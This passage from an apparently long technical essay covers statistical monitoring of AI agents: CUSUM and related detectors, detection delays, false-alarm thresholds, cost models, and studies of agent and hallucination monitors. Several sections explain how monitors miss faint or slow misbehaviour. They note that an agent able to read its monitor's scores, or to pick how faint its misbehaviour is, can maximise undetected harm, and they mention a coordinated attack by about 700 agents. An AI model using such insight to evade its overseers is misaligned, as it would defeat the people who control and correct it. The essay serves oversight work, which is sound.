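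The choice of test runs also changes the result. On a second, larger set of StepShield runs, the same judge flagged 36% of the clean runs, and only 59% of its catches were timely. Felicia and colleagues think the clean runs in that set were unusually hard for the judge. An operator can't know in advance which set the agent's real work will resemble.

A monitor with a high AUROC may still catch little misbehaviour at the threshold the operator needs. According to the table above, an AUROC of 0.92 should mean a delay of four or five actions. Gao tested a monitor with that AUROC on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. The monitor used the agent's activations, the numbers its model computes internally, to predict whether the agent would obey those instructions. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught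 none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a threshold that allows few false alarms depends on the highest scores given to harmless actions. If a handful of harmless actions score above nearly all the harmful ones, AUROC hardly changes, but the threshold has to be set above that handful, so the monitor misses nearly all the harmful actions.

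### How close a real monitor comes to the limit

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below log(γ)/D, where γ is the average time between false alarms and D is the divergence between everything the detector observes before the change and everything it observes after. Itkin measured how far real detectors are from this limit on a related problem, detecting when a language model starts to hallucinate, or state things its sources don't support.

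The test data were 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Of these answers, 943 contained at least one such passage. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the probability the model gave it. Itkin estimated that the measurements together carry about 3.5 units of evidence per token. With one false alarm every 100 tokens, the limit is log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

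Itkin's fastest detector was a learned CUSUM. A neural network processes the answer from left to right and estimates the probability that the current token belongs to a hallucination. The detector converts this probability to log-odds, subtracts the midpoint between the averages for good and bad tokens, and adds the result to a running sum, which is reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The network replaces the two known score distributions that ordinary CUSUM requires.

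| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, each token alone | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token alone | 17.9 | 40% |
| Neural network with a simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The delays leave out the onsets that each detector missed, which were the majority. When Itkin counted every miss as lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Chance could also account for some of the catches. If an alarm sounded at random about once every 100 tokens, and a 120-token answer went wrong halfway through, the alarm would catch the onset about a quarter of the time, with an average delay of 27 tokens. Logistic regression did hardly better. The learned CUSUM was clearly faster than chance, but it needs a test with much rarer false alarms before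 anyone could rely on its catch rate.

Most of the improvement came from better scores. Moving from logistic regression to decision trees, which still judge each token separately, shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the trees shortened it by another 4.5. The network's score had an information rate of only 0.78 out of the available 3.5. The formula then gives a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half of what Itkin observed. Rescaling the network's confidence made no difference, because the information rate depends on how far apart the two groups of scores are relative to their spread. An operator who wants a shorter delay should probably work on the score first.

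### Evidence needs time to build up

CUSUM is most useful when misbehaviour lasts for many actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) studied this with 2,823 agent runs across three agent frameworks and four language models. The main monitor learned only from healthy runs. It predicted the next step's telemetry, which includes the text the agent produced, the tools it used and any errors, and then ran CUSUM on the prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that measures how unusual each step is without using earlier steps.

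In 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the CUSUM monitor's advantage over the simpler monitor grew with the number of steps left after onset. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher with three steps or fewer left, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs that Dubey did not help make, CUSUM caught 51% of failures with at least nine steps left, and the simpler monitor caught 17%. Neither caught any with three steps or fewer left. Since 61% of the failures in that collection ended within three steps, CUSUM caught only 4.8% overall, despite an AUROC of 0.745.

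Detection rates sorted by steps remaining are therefore much more useful than a single overall rate. They also show roughly how often the delay is longer than three actions, or nine, which an average delay doesn't show.

How quickly a monitor gathers evidence also depends on the kind of failure. Across nine sets of real runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops, but at most 20% of those that had received the wrong document. An operator should estimate a separate delay for each kind, because averaging the information rates understates the average delay. If half of all incidents have a rate of 2 and half have a rate of 0.125, the average rate is about 1.06, which suggests a delay of 8 actions. The true average delay is 27 actions, because the incidents with the lower rate take 49 actions each.

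When an exact rule exists, a monitor can detect some failures from a single action, without accumulating evidence. Dubey also wrote exact checks of this kind, such as recalculating a total from the figures the agent's tools had returned. In one comparison, these checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17%. But the checks covered tasks with a known correct procedure, and much of what agents do has none.

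### Scores that stay calm while the work goes wrong

A monitor can't detect a change that doesn't affect its scores, however long it runs. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three language models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking stock in several warehouses, with a question to answer at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the models instead received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher.

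Şenol then tested whether measures that don't require the right answers would have given a warning, and found none that gave a reliable early warning across the three models. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with a full set of measurements, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed. A CUSUM set to detect a fall in similarity would therefore have moved away from its threshold. Logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with the wrong stock figure can still reason from it quite consistently.

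Even a monitor that knew which answers were right would learn little from one conversation. Şenol calculates the smallest fall in accuracy that a test on n answers can reliably reveal:

smallest detectable fall = (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall. The formula is set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest fall that 20 answers can reveal is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 20 answers from each of six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and using 18 conversations lowers it to 5. These figures assume that the monitor checks the data once, and a monitor that checks repeatedly needs a larger fall.

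Pooling works well for detecting a change that affects every conversation at once, such as a faulty model update, but it's a poor way to find one misbehaving agent among many, because the agents behaving normally dilute the evidence.

### Counting in actions and in minutes

CUSUM counts actions, but in some monitors the evidence fades with time. A typical design adds to a score whenever something looks wrong and halves the score every few minutes. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent through such a monitor with a 150-second half-life, changing only the time between actions.

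With a second or less between actions, the alarm came on in every run and stayed on. With a minute between actions, it came on in one run out of 20, and with two and a half minutes or more it never came on, although the agent's behaviour was the same each time. A CUSUM that counted errors per action raised its alarms at the same actions whatever the pace.

Modgil found a similar split with a simpler monitor. Each error adds 0.15 to the monitor's score, which halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches 0.7. An agent that acts every 1.5 seconds triggers the alarm with five errors in a row. The agent in the running example acts every 86 seconds, so the score loses a third of its value between actions. Even if every action were an error, the score would never pass 0.46. An agent that takes more than 52 seconds between actions can't trigger the alarm.

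The 1.5-second pace is the median Modgil measured for a small, fast model working on small programs. A later correction to the paper notes that more capable models in a commercial coding tool acted more slowly. An operator who uses a fading score therefore has to readjust it whenever the agent gets faster or slower.

A measure of the delay in minutes is still needed, because people's response time doesn't depend on how fast the agent acts, and some harm grows by the hour. At 1.5 seconds per action, the 15-action delay in the running example lasts only 23 seconds, and the harm before the alarm is the same as with a slower agent. But if people then take an hour to respond, the agent can take about 2,400 actions in that time instead of 42, which at $1,000 each would cost $2.4 million.

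The monitor's own speed matters for the same reason. *The Agent Knew* (2026) timed a monitor that reasons in writing about each action. It took 33 seconds per check, while the agents took between 5.8 and 30 seconds per turn. If the fastest agent keeps working during a check, it takes five or six more actions before the result arrives. If the monitor also checks one action at a time, the delay grows for as long as the agent runs. Running the checks in parallel keeps the delay from growing, but each result still arrives 33 seconds late. A simpler detector that read the agent's internal activations took less than 20 millionths of a second.

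### When the kind of misbehaviour is unknown

The estimate of I holds for the kinds of misbehaviour in the records. For a new kind, the standard remedy is the *generalised likelihood ratio*, which tries every possible onset and every possible size of shift and keeps the combination that fits best. For normal scores with mean 0 and variance 1, the evidence after n actions is

G(n) = the largest value, over all k, of (sum of the last k scores)² / 2k

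counting only positive sums. In the ten-score example from the first section, the best fit at action 10 is k = 5. The last five scores add up to 6.4, so G = 6.4²/10 ≈ 4.1, with an estimated shift of 1.28 and an onset at action 6, which is correct. CUSUM, which had the advantage of knowing the shift, reached 3.9. The generalised version reaches a higher figure because it picks the best fit after seeing the scores, so it needs a higher threshold for the same false-alarm spacing.

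Trying every possible onset also becomes slow as the record grows. Monitors often save time by estimating the new behaviour from a fixed window of recent actions, but Jarboui and Perchet (2021) point out in *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters* that this delays detection by at least the length of the window. Their adaptive method uses the theoretical detection delay to select the recent observations that probably came after the change. It learns the new behaviour from those and the old behaviour from the rest, and the computation per observation stays constant.

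The more quantities a flexible detector has to estimate, the longer it takes to detect a change. Itkin tried a generalised likelihood ratio on the 64 numbers that make up the neural network's internal state. Its delay was 18.1 tokens, against 11.5 for CUSUM on the network's single score, because searching so many directions turns up apparent changes in pure noise, and the threshold has to be raised to exclude them. The method probably works better on one or two well-chosen scores.

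An operator can check how well an estimate carries over to new kinds of misbehaviour by leaving out one kind at a time. Felicia and colleagues removed each category's examples from their judge's instructions and then tested the judge on that category. The share of timely catches fell by only 0.02 on average, but the omitted categories were familiar security offences, and a truly new kind of misbehaviour might be much harder to recognise.

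### Dependent scores and shifting baselines

Dependence between successive scores also makes the delay hard to predict. In Itkin's data, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and scores stayed correlated for about 22 tokens. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens. The formula that ignores dependence predicted 5.9, and the textbook correction for dependence predicted 126 because it assumes a delay much longer than 22 tokens.

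When formulas disagree this much, measuring the delay directly is safer. The operator runs the finished monitor over complete records in order and counts the actions between alarms in records of good behaviour, and from onset to alarm in records of misbehaviour. Margins of error should come from resampling whole runs, as Itkin did with whole answers, because resampling single actions would treat them as independent. This method needs a lot of data. At γ = 10,000, the agent in the running example needs 100 days of good behaviour to produce about ten false alarms.

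Running CUSUM on prediction errors, the usual remedy for dependence, also helps when an agent changes tasks. Yao Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring should generally look for a change in how the system behaves given its history. When an agent moves from writing code to running tests, its scores will change, but a good predictor accounts for this, so the prediction errors stay small.

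No predictor can cover all good behaviour, and a new model or a new set of tasks can make good behaviour look suspicious. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents that used one language model and applied it to agents that used another for the same tasks. It raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53, little better than guessing. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy runs of the second model, its AUROC was 0.89. Refitting took less than two seconds, so most of the effort is in collecting the healthy runs.

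The new baseline must not contain the problem the monitor is meant to detect. In Şenol's conversations the decline began at the first turn, so a baseline built from the early turns would have included part of the failure. Someone should check the records before recalibration, and the operator should keep a fixed set of old records for comparison. Otherwise a monitor that recalibrates itself every week may stop flagging misbehaviour that grows gradually.

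### When people disagree about the onset

Reviewers can label the onset of misbehaviour fairly consistently if the question is precise. The StepShield reviewers, who looked for the first step that violated the task's limits, reached an agreement of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Modgil reports an agreement of only 0.047, on a similar scale, among three trained people who marked where they would have interrupted a coding agent. That choice depends on how much trouble each person is willing to tolerate, so operators should ask reviewers to mark the first harmful action instead.

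A wrong onset label affects both the information rate and the delay. Suppose that in the running example a reviewer marks the onset of a stretch of 15 harmful actions five actions early. A quarter of the 20 actions labelled harmful are then harmless, which lowers the estimated μ from 1 to 0.75 and I from 0.5 to 0.28. The predicted delay rises from 15 actions to 25. If the label is instead five actions late, every measured delay is five actions too short.

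The simplest remedy is to record the earliest and latest defensible onset for each incident. The operator should then exclude actions between the two from the estimate of I, and calculate the delay from each.

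## Choosing the alarm threshold

Once an operator has estimated the information rate I, they still have to choose how much evidence the monitor should collect before it raises an alarm. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but brings more false alarms. In the running example, the operator chose to tolerate one false alarm every ten days without working out the costs. At the prices used below, the best spacing is one every hundred days.

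### The best possible tradeoff

Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that Page, who devised CUSUM, wanted a procedure that was easy to use and worked reasonably well, as Walter Shewhart had before him. Neither had proved that his procedure was optimal.

In 1971 Gary Lorden stated the problem precisely enough to allow a proof. Among detectors whose false alarms are at least γ apart on average, he defined the best as the one with the smallest worst-case average delay, where the worst case covers every possible time of onset and every possible run of scores before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to this ideal when false alarms are rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any γ, if the threshold makes the average spacing between false alarms exactly γ. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that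 their distributions before and after onset are known.

Under those assumptions, no other way of combining the same scores can improve on CUSUM's worst-case delay. An operator who wants a shorter delay has to find a more informative score or accept more false alarms. Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. By the logarithmic rule from the previous section, the delay is about ln(γ)/I, so at I = 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 actions. The rule does not hold for misbehaviour so faint that I is close to zero.

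Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later result by Moustakides that helps to decide whether planning for the worst case is reasonable. Lorden's criterion fits an adversary who sees everything the monitor sees and picks the worst moment to start. A milder criterion, from Moshe Pollak, fits an adversary who knows only how well the monitor performs. An agent that can read its monitor's scores is an adversary of Lorden's kind, but an attacker who plants instructions in a web page probably can't see the scores. For CUSUM, the choice of criterion doesn't change the estimate, because the worst-case delay is the same under both.

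A CUSUM with threshold h has a false-alarm spacing of at least e^h, so h = ln(γ) is a quick choice that is always high enough, but usually too high. In the running example, where γ = 10,000, it gives 9.2 when 7.36 would be enough, which delays detection by nearly four actions. At $1,000 an action, a short simulation to find the right threshold would pay for itself in the first incident.

### When the chance of onset is known

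Albert Shiryaev took a different approach in the 1960s. His method starts from a prior probability ρ that the agent goes wrong at any given action, and after each score it updates the probability that onset has already happened. In terms of odds, the update is

odds(n) = [ (odds(n−1) + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ] × f₁(x(n)) / f₀(x(n))

The monitor raises an alarm when the probability reaches a chosen level. If that level is 95%, at most 5% of alarms are false. Shiryaev proved that, if ρ is correct and the same at every action, this rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm.

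The probability of misbehaviour that Shiryaev's method calculates depends heavily on the prior, which is how often agents are assumed to go wrong. In the first section's example, CUSUM raised its alarm at action 10. If agents go wrong once in 100 actions, Shiryaev's method puts the probability of misbehaviour after those ten scores at 64%. If they go wrong once in a million actions, the same scores give a probability of about one in 6,000. CUSUM would raise the alarm in both cases because it ignores how common misbehaviour is.

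This makes Shiryaev's method attractive for accidents that happen at a fairly steady rate and for which the operator has good records. The prior can also change from one action to the next. Suppose agents normally go wrong once in a million actions, but 1% of the time just after reading an untrusted web page. Raising ρ to 1% for that action adds ln(10,000), or about nine units of evidence, which the monitor would otherwise need about 18 harmful actions to collect. For the same reason, an operator who puts the risk at one in a million when it's really one in 100 detects the misbehaviour about 18 actions later.

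CUSUM is the safer choice for a new deployment with no record of incidents, and for any deployment where an attacker may choose when the misbehaviour starts. According to Xie and colleagues, it also comes close to the best possible delay under Shiryaev's criterion if the chance of onset per action is small enough.

Halme and Koivunen compared the methods on a simulated shift of half a standard deviation, with every detector set to give a false alarm once in 1,000 observations. CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, when the shift came at the start. When the shift came later, two versions of Shiryaev's method and the related Shiryaev–Roberts method detected it faster.

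Shiryaev–Roberts needs no prior. It adds up the evidence for every possible onset, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Shiryaev–Roberts is the best detector for a change that comes after a very long time, a case that *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) treats as a separate branch of the theory. It may therefore suit an agent that runs for months and triggers many false alarms before anything goes wrong.

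### Putting both costs into one sum

These results don't determine which γ the operator should choose. In 1956 A. J. Duncan proposed answering that kind of question in financial terms. His *economic design* of control charts adds up the cost of a chart's false alarms and the factory's losses before the chart detects a real fault, then picks the settings with the best overall result. Later versions include more items. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) lists the costs of production before and after the fault, false alarms, finding and repairing the fault, and sampling.

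The choice of cost formula can be contentious. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) builds on a popular formula that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986, but the 2017 paper calls the same formula a fallacy for charts that, like CUSUM, combine past observations with the current one.

A much simpler sum is enough for an AI agent. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, including the responder's time and the agent's lost work. Let ρ be the chance of onset per action, r the harm per action after onset, and R the response time, measured in actions. If the monitor reads every action anyway, its running cost is the same at any threshold, and so is the cost of repairs after a fixed amount of harm. What remains is an average cost per action of

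C/γ + ρ × r × (detection delay + R)

The first term is the cost of false alarms, and the second is the expected harm. Now replace the detection delay with ln(γ)/I. As γ rises, the first term falls at a rate of C/γ² and the second rises at a rate of ρr/(Iγ). The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

best γ = (C × I) / (ρ × r)

Suppose a false alarm costs $200, I is 0.5, agents go wrong once in a million actions, and each harmful action does $1,000 of damage. Then the best spacing between false alarms is (200 × 0.5)/(0.000001 × 1,000), or 100,000 actions. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would have one false alarm every 100 days. The table shows the average daily cost at this and other spacings, assuming a one-hour response.

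| False-alarm spacing γ | False alarms | Harm during detection | Harm during response | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200.0 | $10.5 | $41.7 | $252.2 |
| 10,000 | $20.0 | $15.0 | $41.7 | $76.7 |
| 100,000 | $2.0 | $19.6 | $41.7 | $63.3 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.2 | $24.2 | $41.7 | $66.1 |

Spacing false alarms ten times too far apart adds less than $3 a day to the cost, while spacing them ten times too close together adds more than $13. An operator who is unsure of the right spacing should therefore lean towards fewer false alarms, at least where harm is steady and the estimate of I is reliable.

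The least certain input is usually ρ, because few operators have seen enough incidents to estimate it. If the true rate is ten times higher than the operator thinks, the best spacing is 10,000, and keeping it at 100,000 costs about $615 a day instead of $587, an increase of 5%. A rough guess at ρ is therefore good enough to choose a threshold, but not to predict the total harm, which rises almost tenfold in this example.

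#### Why one formula gives 23 actions and the other 20

At γ = 100,000 the logarithmic rule gives a delay of ln(100,000)/0.5, or 23 actions. The table uses the formula for a continuous stream of evidence from the first section, which gives 19.6. For large γ that formula is very nearly

detection delay ≈ (ln(γ) + ln(I) − 1) / I

so the gap between the two is (1 − ln(I))/I, or 3.4 actions. Two of these actions come from the reset to zero, which saves the monitor one unit of evidence on average. The other 1.4 come from the threshold. The logarithmic rule assumes a threshold of ln(γ), or 11.5, but 10.8 is enough, because at I = 0.5 the sum moves slowly and gets fewer chances to reach the threshold by luck.

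The gap stays at 3.4 actions however large γ becomes, so it shrinks as a share of the delay. The logarithmic rule is correct in that sense. The gap also has no effect on the best spacing, because it doesn't depend on γ. The rule is fine for choosing a threshold, but the closed formula is better for estimating harm.

#### Where the response time goes

The response time R doesn't appear in the formula for the best spacing. A one-hour response adds about $42,000 to every incident regardless of the threshold, so changing the threshold can't compensate for it. In the table, harm during the response makes up two thirds of the total cost at the best spacing.

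The response time doesn't affect the choice of threshold only when harm is steady. When the harm rate doubles every ten actions, each extra action of detection delay does about 18 times as much harm with a one-hour response as with an instant one. The operator should then accept more false alarms in exchange for faster detection. Halme and Koivunen also give the detector that Poor found best for exponential penalties, which is CUSUM with a small constant, in this case 0.069, added to the evidence from every action.

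#### Most alarms will be false

At the best spacing, the number of false alarms for each real onset is 1/(ργ), which simplifies to r/(C × I), or ten in the example. The threshold is still right even though more than 90% of the alarms are false, because checking ten false alarms costs $2,000, the same as two harmful actions at $1,000 each.

When attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. People often find this hard to accept, and Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the base-rate fallacy made the problem well known in computer security. An operator could insist that 95% of alarms be real, but if misbehaviour begins only once in a million actions, the monitor would need about 30 actions to reach that level of certainty. The extra ten actions would add about $10,000 in harm to each incident and save less than $2,000 in false alarms.

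### Many agents at once

The total number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent triggers a false alarm every 10,000 actions on average, 100 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day trigger ten a day. To reduce the total to one every ten days, the rate for a single agent, the operator would have to raise the average spacing to a million actions per agent, which lengthens the detection delay from 15 actions to 24. Keeping the total number of false alarms constant across N agents adds about ln(N)/I actions to the delay.

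The cost formula suggests that operators shouldn't automatically raise the threshold as they add agents. Doubling the number of agents doubles the false alarms, but it also doubles the expected number of real incidents, so the best spacing between false alarms for each agent stays at 100,000. The 100 agents would then produce one false alarm a day and one real incident every ten days. If that is more than the staff can handle, hiring another responder may be cheaper than waiting longer for every alarm.

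Another option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. Halme and Koivunen explain that this is straightforward with a reliable prior, because the operator can use Shiryaev's method with the same probability threshold for every agent. Without a prior, guaranteeing the rate for every possible pattern of onsets is very demanding, because if no agent ever goes wrong, the monitors must have only a small chance of ever raising an alarm, however long they run. Existing methods achieve this by raising the threshold over time, so an agent that goes wrong late can go undetected for a long time. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a looser standard, *error over patience*, which allows more error the longer the monitoring continues. That seems a better fit for agents that run indefinitely.

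Many agents sometimes misbehave together, as when about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor can then add up the agents' separate CUSUM statistics and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This works well even if the agents don't all start at once. But which method is fastest depends on how many agents are affected. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation of 100 data streams, methods designed for a few affected streams did best when only one changed, and they lost their advantage as more changed. Running individual and pooled monitors side by side is a sensible compromise. If each is set to raise false alarms half as often, the total number of false alarms stays about the same and the detection delay grows by only 1.4 actions.

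#### Lessons from monitoring doctors

The same problem arises in medicine. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients for more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. In 2003, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues, and separately Paul Aylin and colleagues, tested sequential monitors on old death records. The monitors could have flagged Shipman years earlier, but they also flagged other doctors. A high death rate can have an innocent cause, such as a practice with many patients in nursing homes.

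One remedy is to adjust each score for the risk of the case. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a CUSUM that does this. When the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the sum and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p), where p is the patient's expected probability of death. A death therefore adds 0.64 if the patient's risk was 5%, but 0.29 if it was 50%. An operator could adjust agents' scores in the same way, so that deleting files counts for much less when the task is to clear out old files than when the task is to write a report.

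England has used CUSUM on a large scale since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system run at Imperial College that issues monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures for all acute non-specialist hospital trusts, the organisations that run the country's general hospitals. If each chart gave a false alarm only once in ten years, a trust with all 122 charts would still get about one false alarm a month. Staff assess each alert before they send it to the hospital. The system was critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, where inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care. This single success doesn't establish a detection rate, but it shows that a monitor with many charts can still be useful if somebody checks the alerts.

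### When alarms pile up

The cost formula assumes that false alarms don't slow down the response to real ones. With enough alarms, this stops being true, because real alarms wait in the same queue as false ones.

Suppose 400 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and trigger a false alarm every 10,000 actions on average. Together they produce 40 false alarms a day. One responder is always on duty and takes an average of 30 minutes per alarm, which is enough to handle 48 a day. If alarms arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from alarm to decision of 1/(48 − 40) of a day, or three hours. With one false alarm every 100,000 actions, there are only four a day, and the average falls to 33 minutes.

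| Spacing γ | False alarms per day | Detection delay (actions) | Response time (actions) | Harm per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 15 | 125 | $140,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 20 | 23 | $42,000 |

The higher threshold delays the alarm by nearly five actions but still prevents most of the harm. The responder in the first row was busy only five sixths of the time, so a team can have this problem well before it looks overloaded.

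Security teams work with far worse ratios than one real alarm in eleven. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%, so analysts must evaluate hundreds or thousands of false alarms. It also cites research that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), however, suggest in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* that analysts become comfortable with high false-alarm rates because the false alarms teach them what normal activity looks like. That view rests partly on personal experience, and comfort could also make analysts quicker to dismiss a real alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026.

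An operator can measure the effect on its own staff, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) offers a good design. Two groups of participants judged simulated alarms, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The experiment compared how many real alarms each group recognised, how often they were right when they called an alarm real, and how long they took. A drill for agent monitoring should use the false-alarm share that the threshold will produce, which is 91% in the running example.

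Teams that get too many alarms also tend to switch some of them off, usually by adding exclusions, such as telling the monitor to ignore a certain command from a certain agent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions accumulate in collections of security rules and stay there. Each one removes a false alarm, but it also removes evidence if an agent later misuses the excluded command. This lowers the information rate even if the threshold stays the same, so operators should measure the rate again after adding exclusions and give each exclusion an expiry date.

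Some alarms can be handled without a person. Xie lists several possible responses, including an audit, a fallback to another system and suspending a single feature. Cheaper responses justify lower thresholds. Suppose the monitor can pause the agent automatically while a second model reviews its recent actions, for a total of $2. The best spacing between false alarms falls to 1,000 actions, and the detection delay falls to about 10.5 actions. If the pause takes effect at once, an incident costs about $10,500, compared with about $61,000 when a person takes an hour to respond. But the reviewing model would have to check about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and each time it wrongly let a misbehaving agent continue, the harm would start again.

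## The worst case for slow, low-level misbehaviour

An agent that does only $34 of harm per action can do about five times as much total harm as the $1,000-per-action agent in the running example, because the monitor takes more than two days to detect the smaller harms. Anyone who has to promise a limit on losses needs to know the largest total loss that such an agent can cause.

The logarithmic rule, delay ≈ ln(γ)/I, holds for a change of fixed size. In their 2025 paper, Ramtin and colleagues studied how long the best possible monitor takes to detect a change that gets fainter as the operator makes false alarms rarer. This could happen if whoever caused the change knew how many false alarms the operator tolerates.

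### Three regimes

How the delay grows with γ depends on the product γμ². When γμ² is large, the delay is roughly (2/μ²) ln(γμ²), so it still grows slowly with γ. If μ shrinks just fast enough to keep γμ² fixed as γ grows, the delay becomes a fixed share of γ (56% when γμ² = 1). If μ shrinks faster still, the delay approaches γ. It can't go higher, because the monitor raises an alarm every γ actions on average even when the agent behaves well, and an alarm raised by chance after the misbehaviour starts still counts as detection.

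Over γ actions, misbehaviour adds γμ to the total of the scores, while chance typically moves that total by about √γ. The change stands out only if γμ is larger than √γ, so the turning point is at about μ = 1/√γ. Watching for more than γ actions would help in principle, but by then the monitor has probably raised a false alarm and started again.

When μ is well above the turning point, fainter misbehaviour does more total harm. Going from μ = 1 to μ = 0.1 cuts the harm per action to a tenth but makes the delay 40 times as long, so the total harm is four times as large. When μ is well below the turning point, fainter misbehaviour does less total harm, because the delay has almost reached its ceiling of γ. Total harm is greatest in between, where μ is of order 1/√γ and the delay is of order γ, so the maximum harm is of order √γ.

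The table applies the closed formulas from the first section to the running example at γ = 10,000. Each row uses a CUSUM set for that row's true μ, and the agent stops as soon as the alarm sounds.

| Shift μ | Harm per action | γμ² | Detection delay (actions) | Accumulated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 10,000 | 15 | $15,000 |
| 0.5 | $500 | 2,500 | 49 | $24,600 |
| 0.1 | $100 | 100 | 605 | $60,500 |
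| 0.034 | $34 | 11.6 | 2,260 | $76,800 |
| 0.01 | $10 | 1 | 5,640 | $56,400 |
| 0.001 | $1 | 0.01 | 9,370 | $9,400 |

Moustakides and colleagues solved the cases μ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 numerically for separate actions and got 605.15 and 5,636.54, so the formulas are very accurate for faint changes. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) explain that they are accurate because the sum barely overshoots the threshold when each action adds very little evidence. They prove that the formulas become exact for normal and exponential scores as the evidence per action approaches zero. The same scaling holds if misbehaviour makes the scores more variable without changing their average.

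If k is the harm per action at μ = 1, here $1,000, the greatest possible harm is

worst-case harm ≈ 0.77 × k × √γ

and it occurs at μ ≈ 3.3/√γ. The peak is very flat: μ = 0.033 and μ = 0.034 give the same loss to the nearest hundred dollars.

If the operator makes false alarms 100 times rarer, at γ = 1,000,000, the harm from loud misbehaviour at μ = 1 grows by a factor of about 1.6, while the worst case grows by a factor of ten, to about $768,000. That worst case is an agent that does $3.30 of harm per action for 233,000 actions, or nearly eight months.

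A better algorithm can't shorten the worst-case delays in the table, because a CUSUM set for the true change already achieves the minimum in every row. Shiryaev–Roberts is faster only when the misbehaviour starts late. In that case, at μ = 0.01, Moustakides and colleagues report an average delay of 3,961 actions for Shiryaev–Roberts and 4,713 for CUSUM. The saving is useful, and much larger than at μ = 1, where the two differ by a seventh of an action, but the delay is still thousands of actions.

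Response time, which dominated the loss from loud misbehaviour, hardly matters here. At $34 an action, an hour's delay in responding adds about $1,400.

### The threshold for the worst case

The previous section's best false-alarm spacing of 100,000 actions assumed loud misbehaviour. For the worst case, the average cost per action is

C/γ + ρ × 0.77 × k × √γ

leaving out the response time as before. The total is lowest at

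best γ = ( 2C / (0.77 × ρ × k) )^(2/3)

If each false alarm costs $200 and misbehaviour starts once in a million actions, this gives a false alarm about every 6,500 actions, or every six or seven days instead of every hundred days.

| Spacing γ | Cost per day if misbehaviour is loud | Cost per day in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | $45 | $93 |
| 100,000 | $22 | $245 |

Planning for the worst case therefore costs an extra $23 a day if all misbehaviour is loud, and saves $152 a day if all of it is as slow as possible. The lower of the two settings is better if the operator expects more than about 13% of onsets to be this slow.

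I doubt that accidents reach that share at exactly the most harmful rate. Someone who knows γ can cause the worst case by choosing μ to match, but a faulty agent overspends at whatever rate its fault produces. The $77,000 figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the harm from accidents than as an estimate of it.

### When harm and visibility are not proportional

All these figures are based on the assumption that halving the harm also halves the shift in the scores. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) let the harm per action grow as D^a, where D is the divergence between good and bad behaviour and a is between 0 and 1. The greatest total harm then grows as γ^(1−a). In the running example, a = 1/2 because D is μ²/2 and harm is proportional to μ.

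The exponent matters a great deal. The rules in the next table all give $15,000 of harm at μ = 1 and differ only in how quickly harm falls as the misbehaviour gets fainter.

| Harm per action | Greatest harm at γ = 10,000, for μ up to 1 | Growth if false alarms become 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
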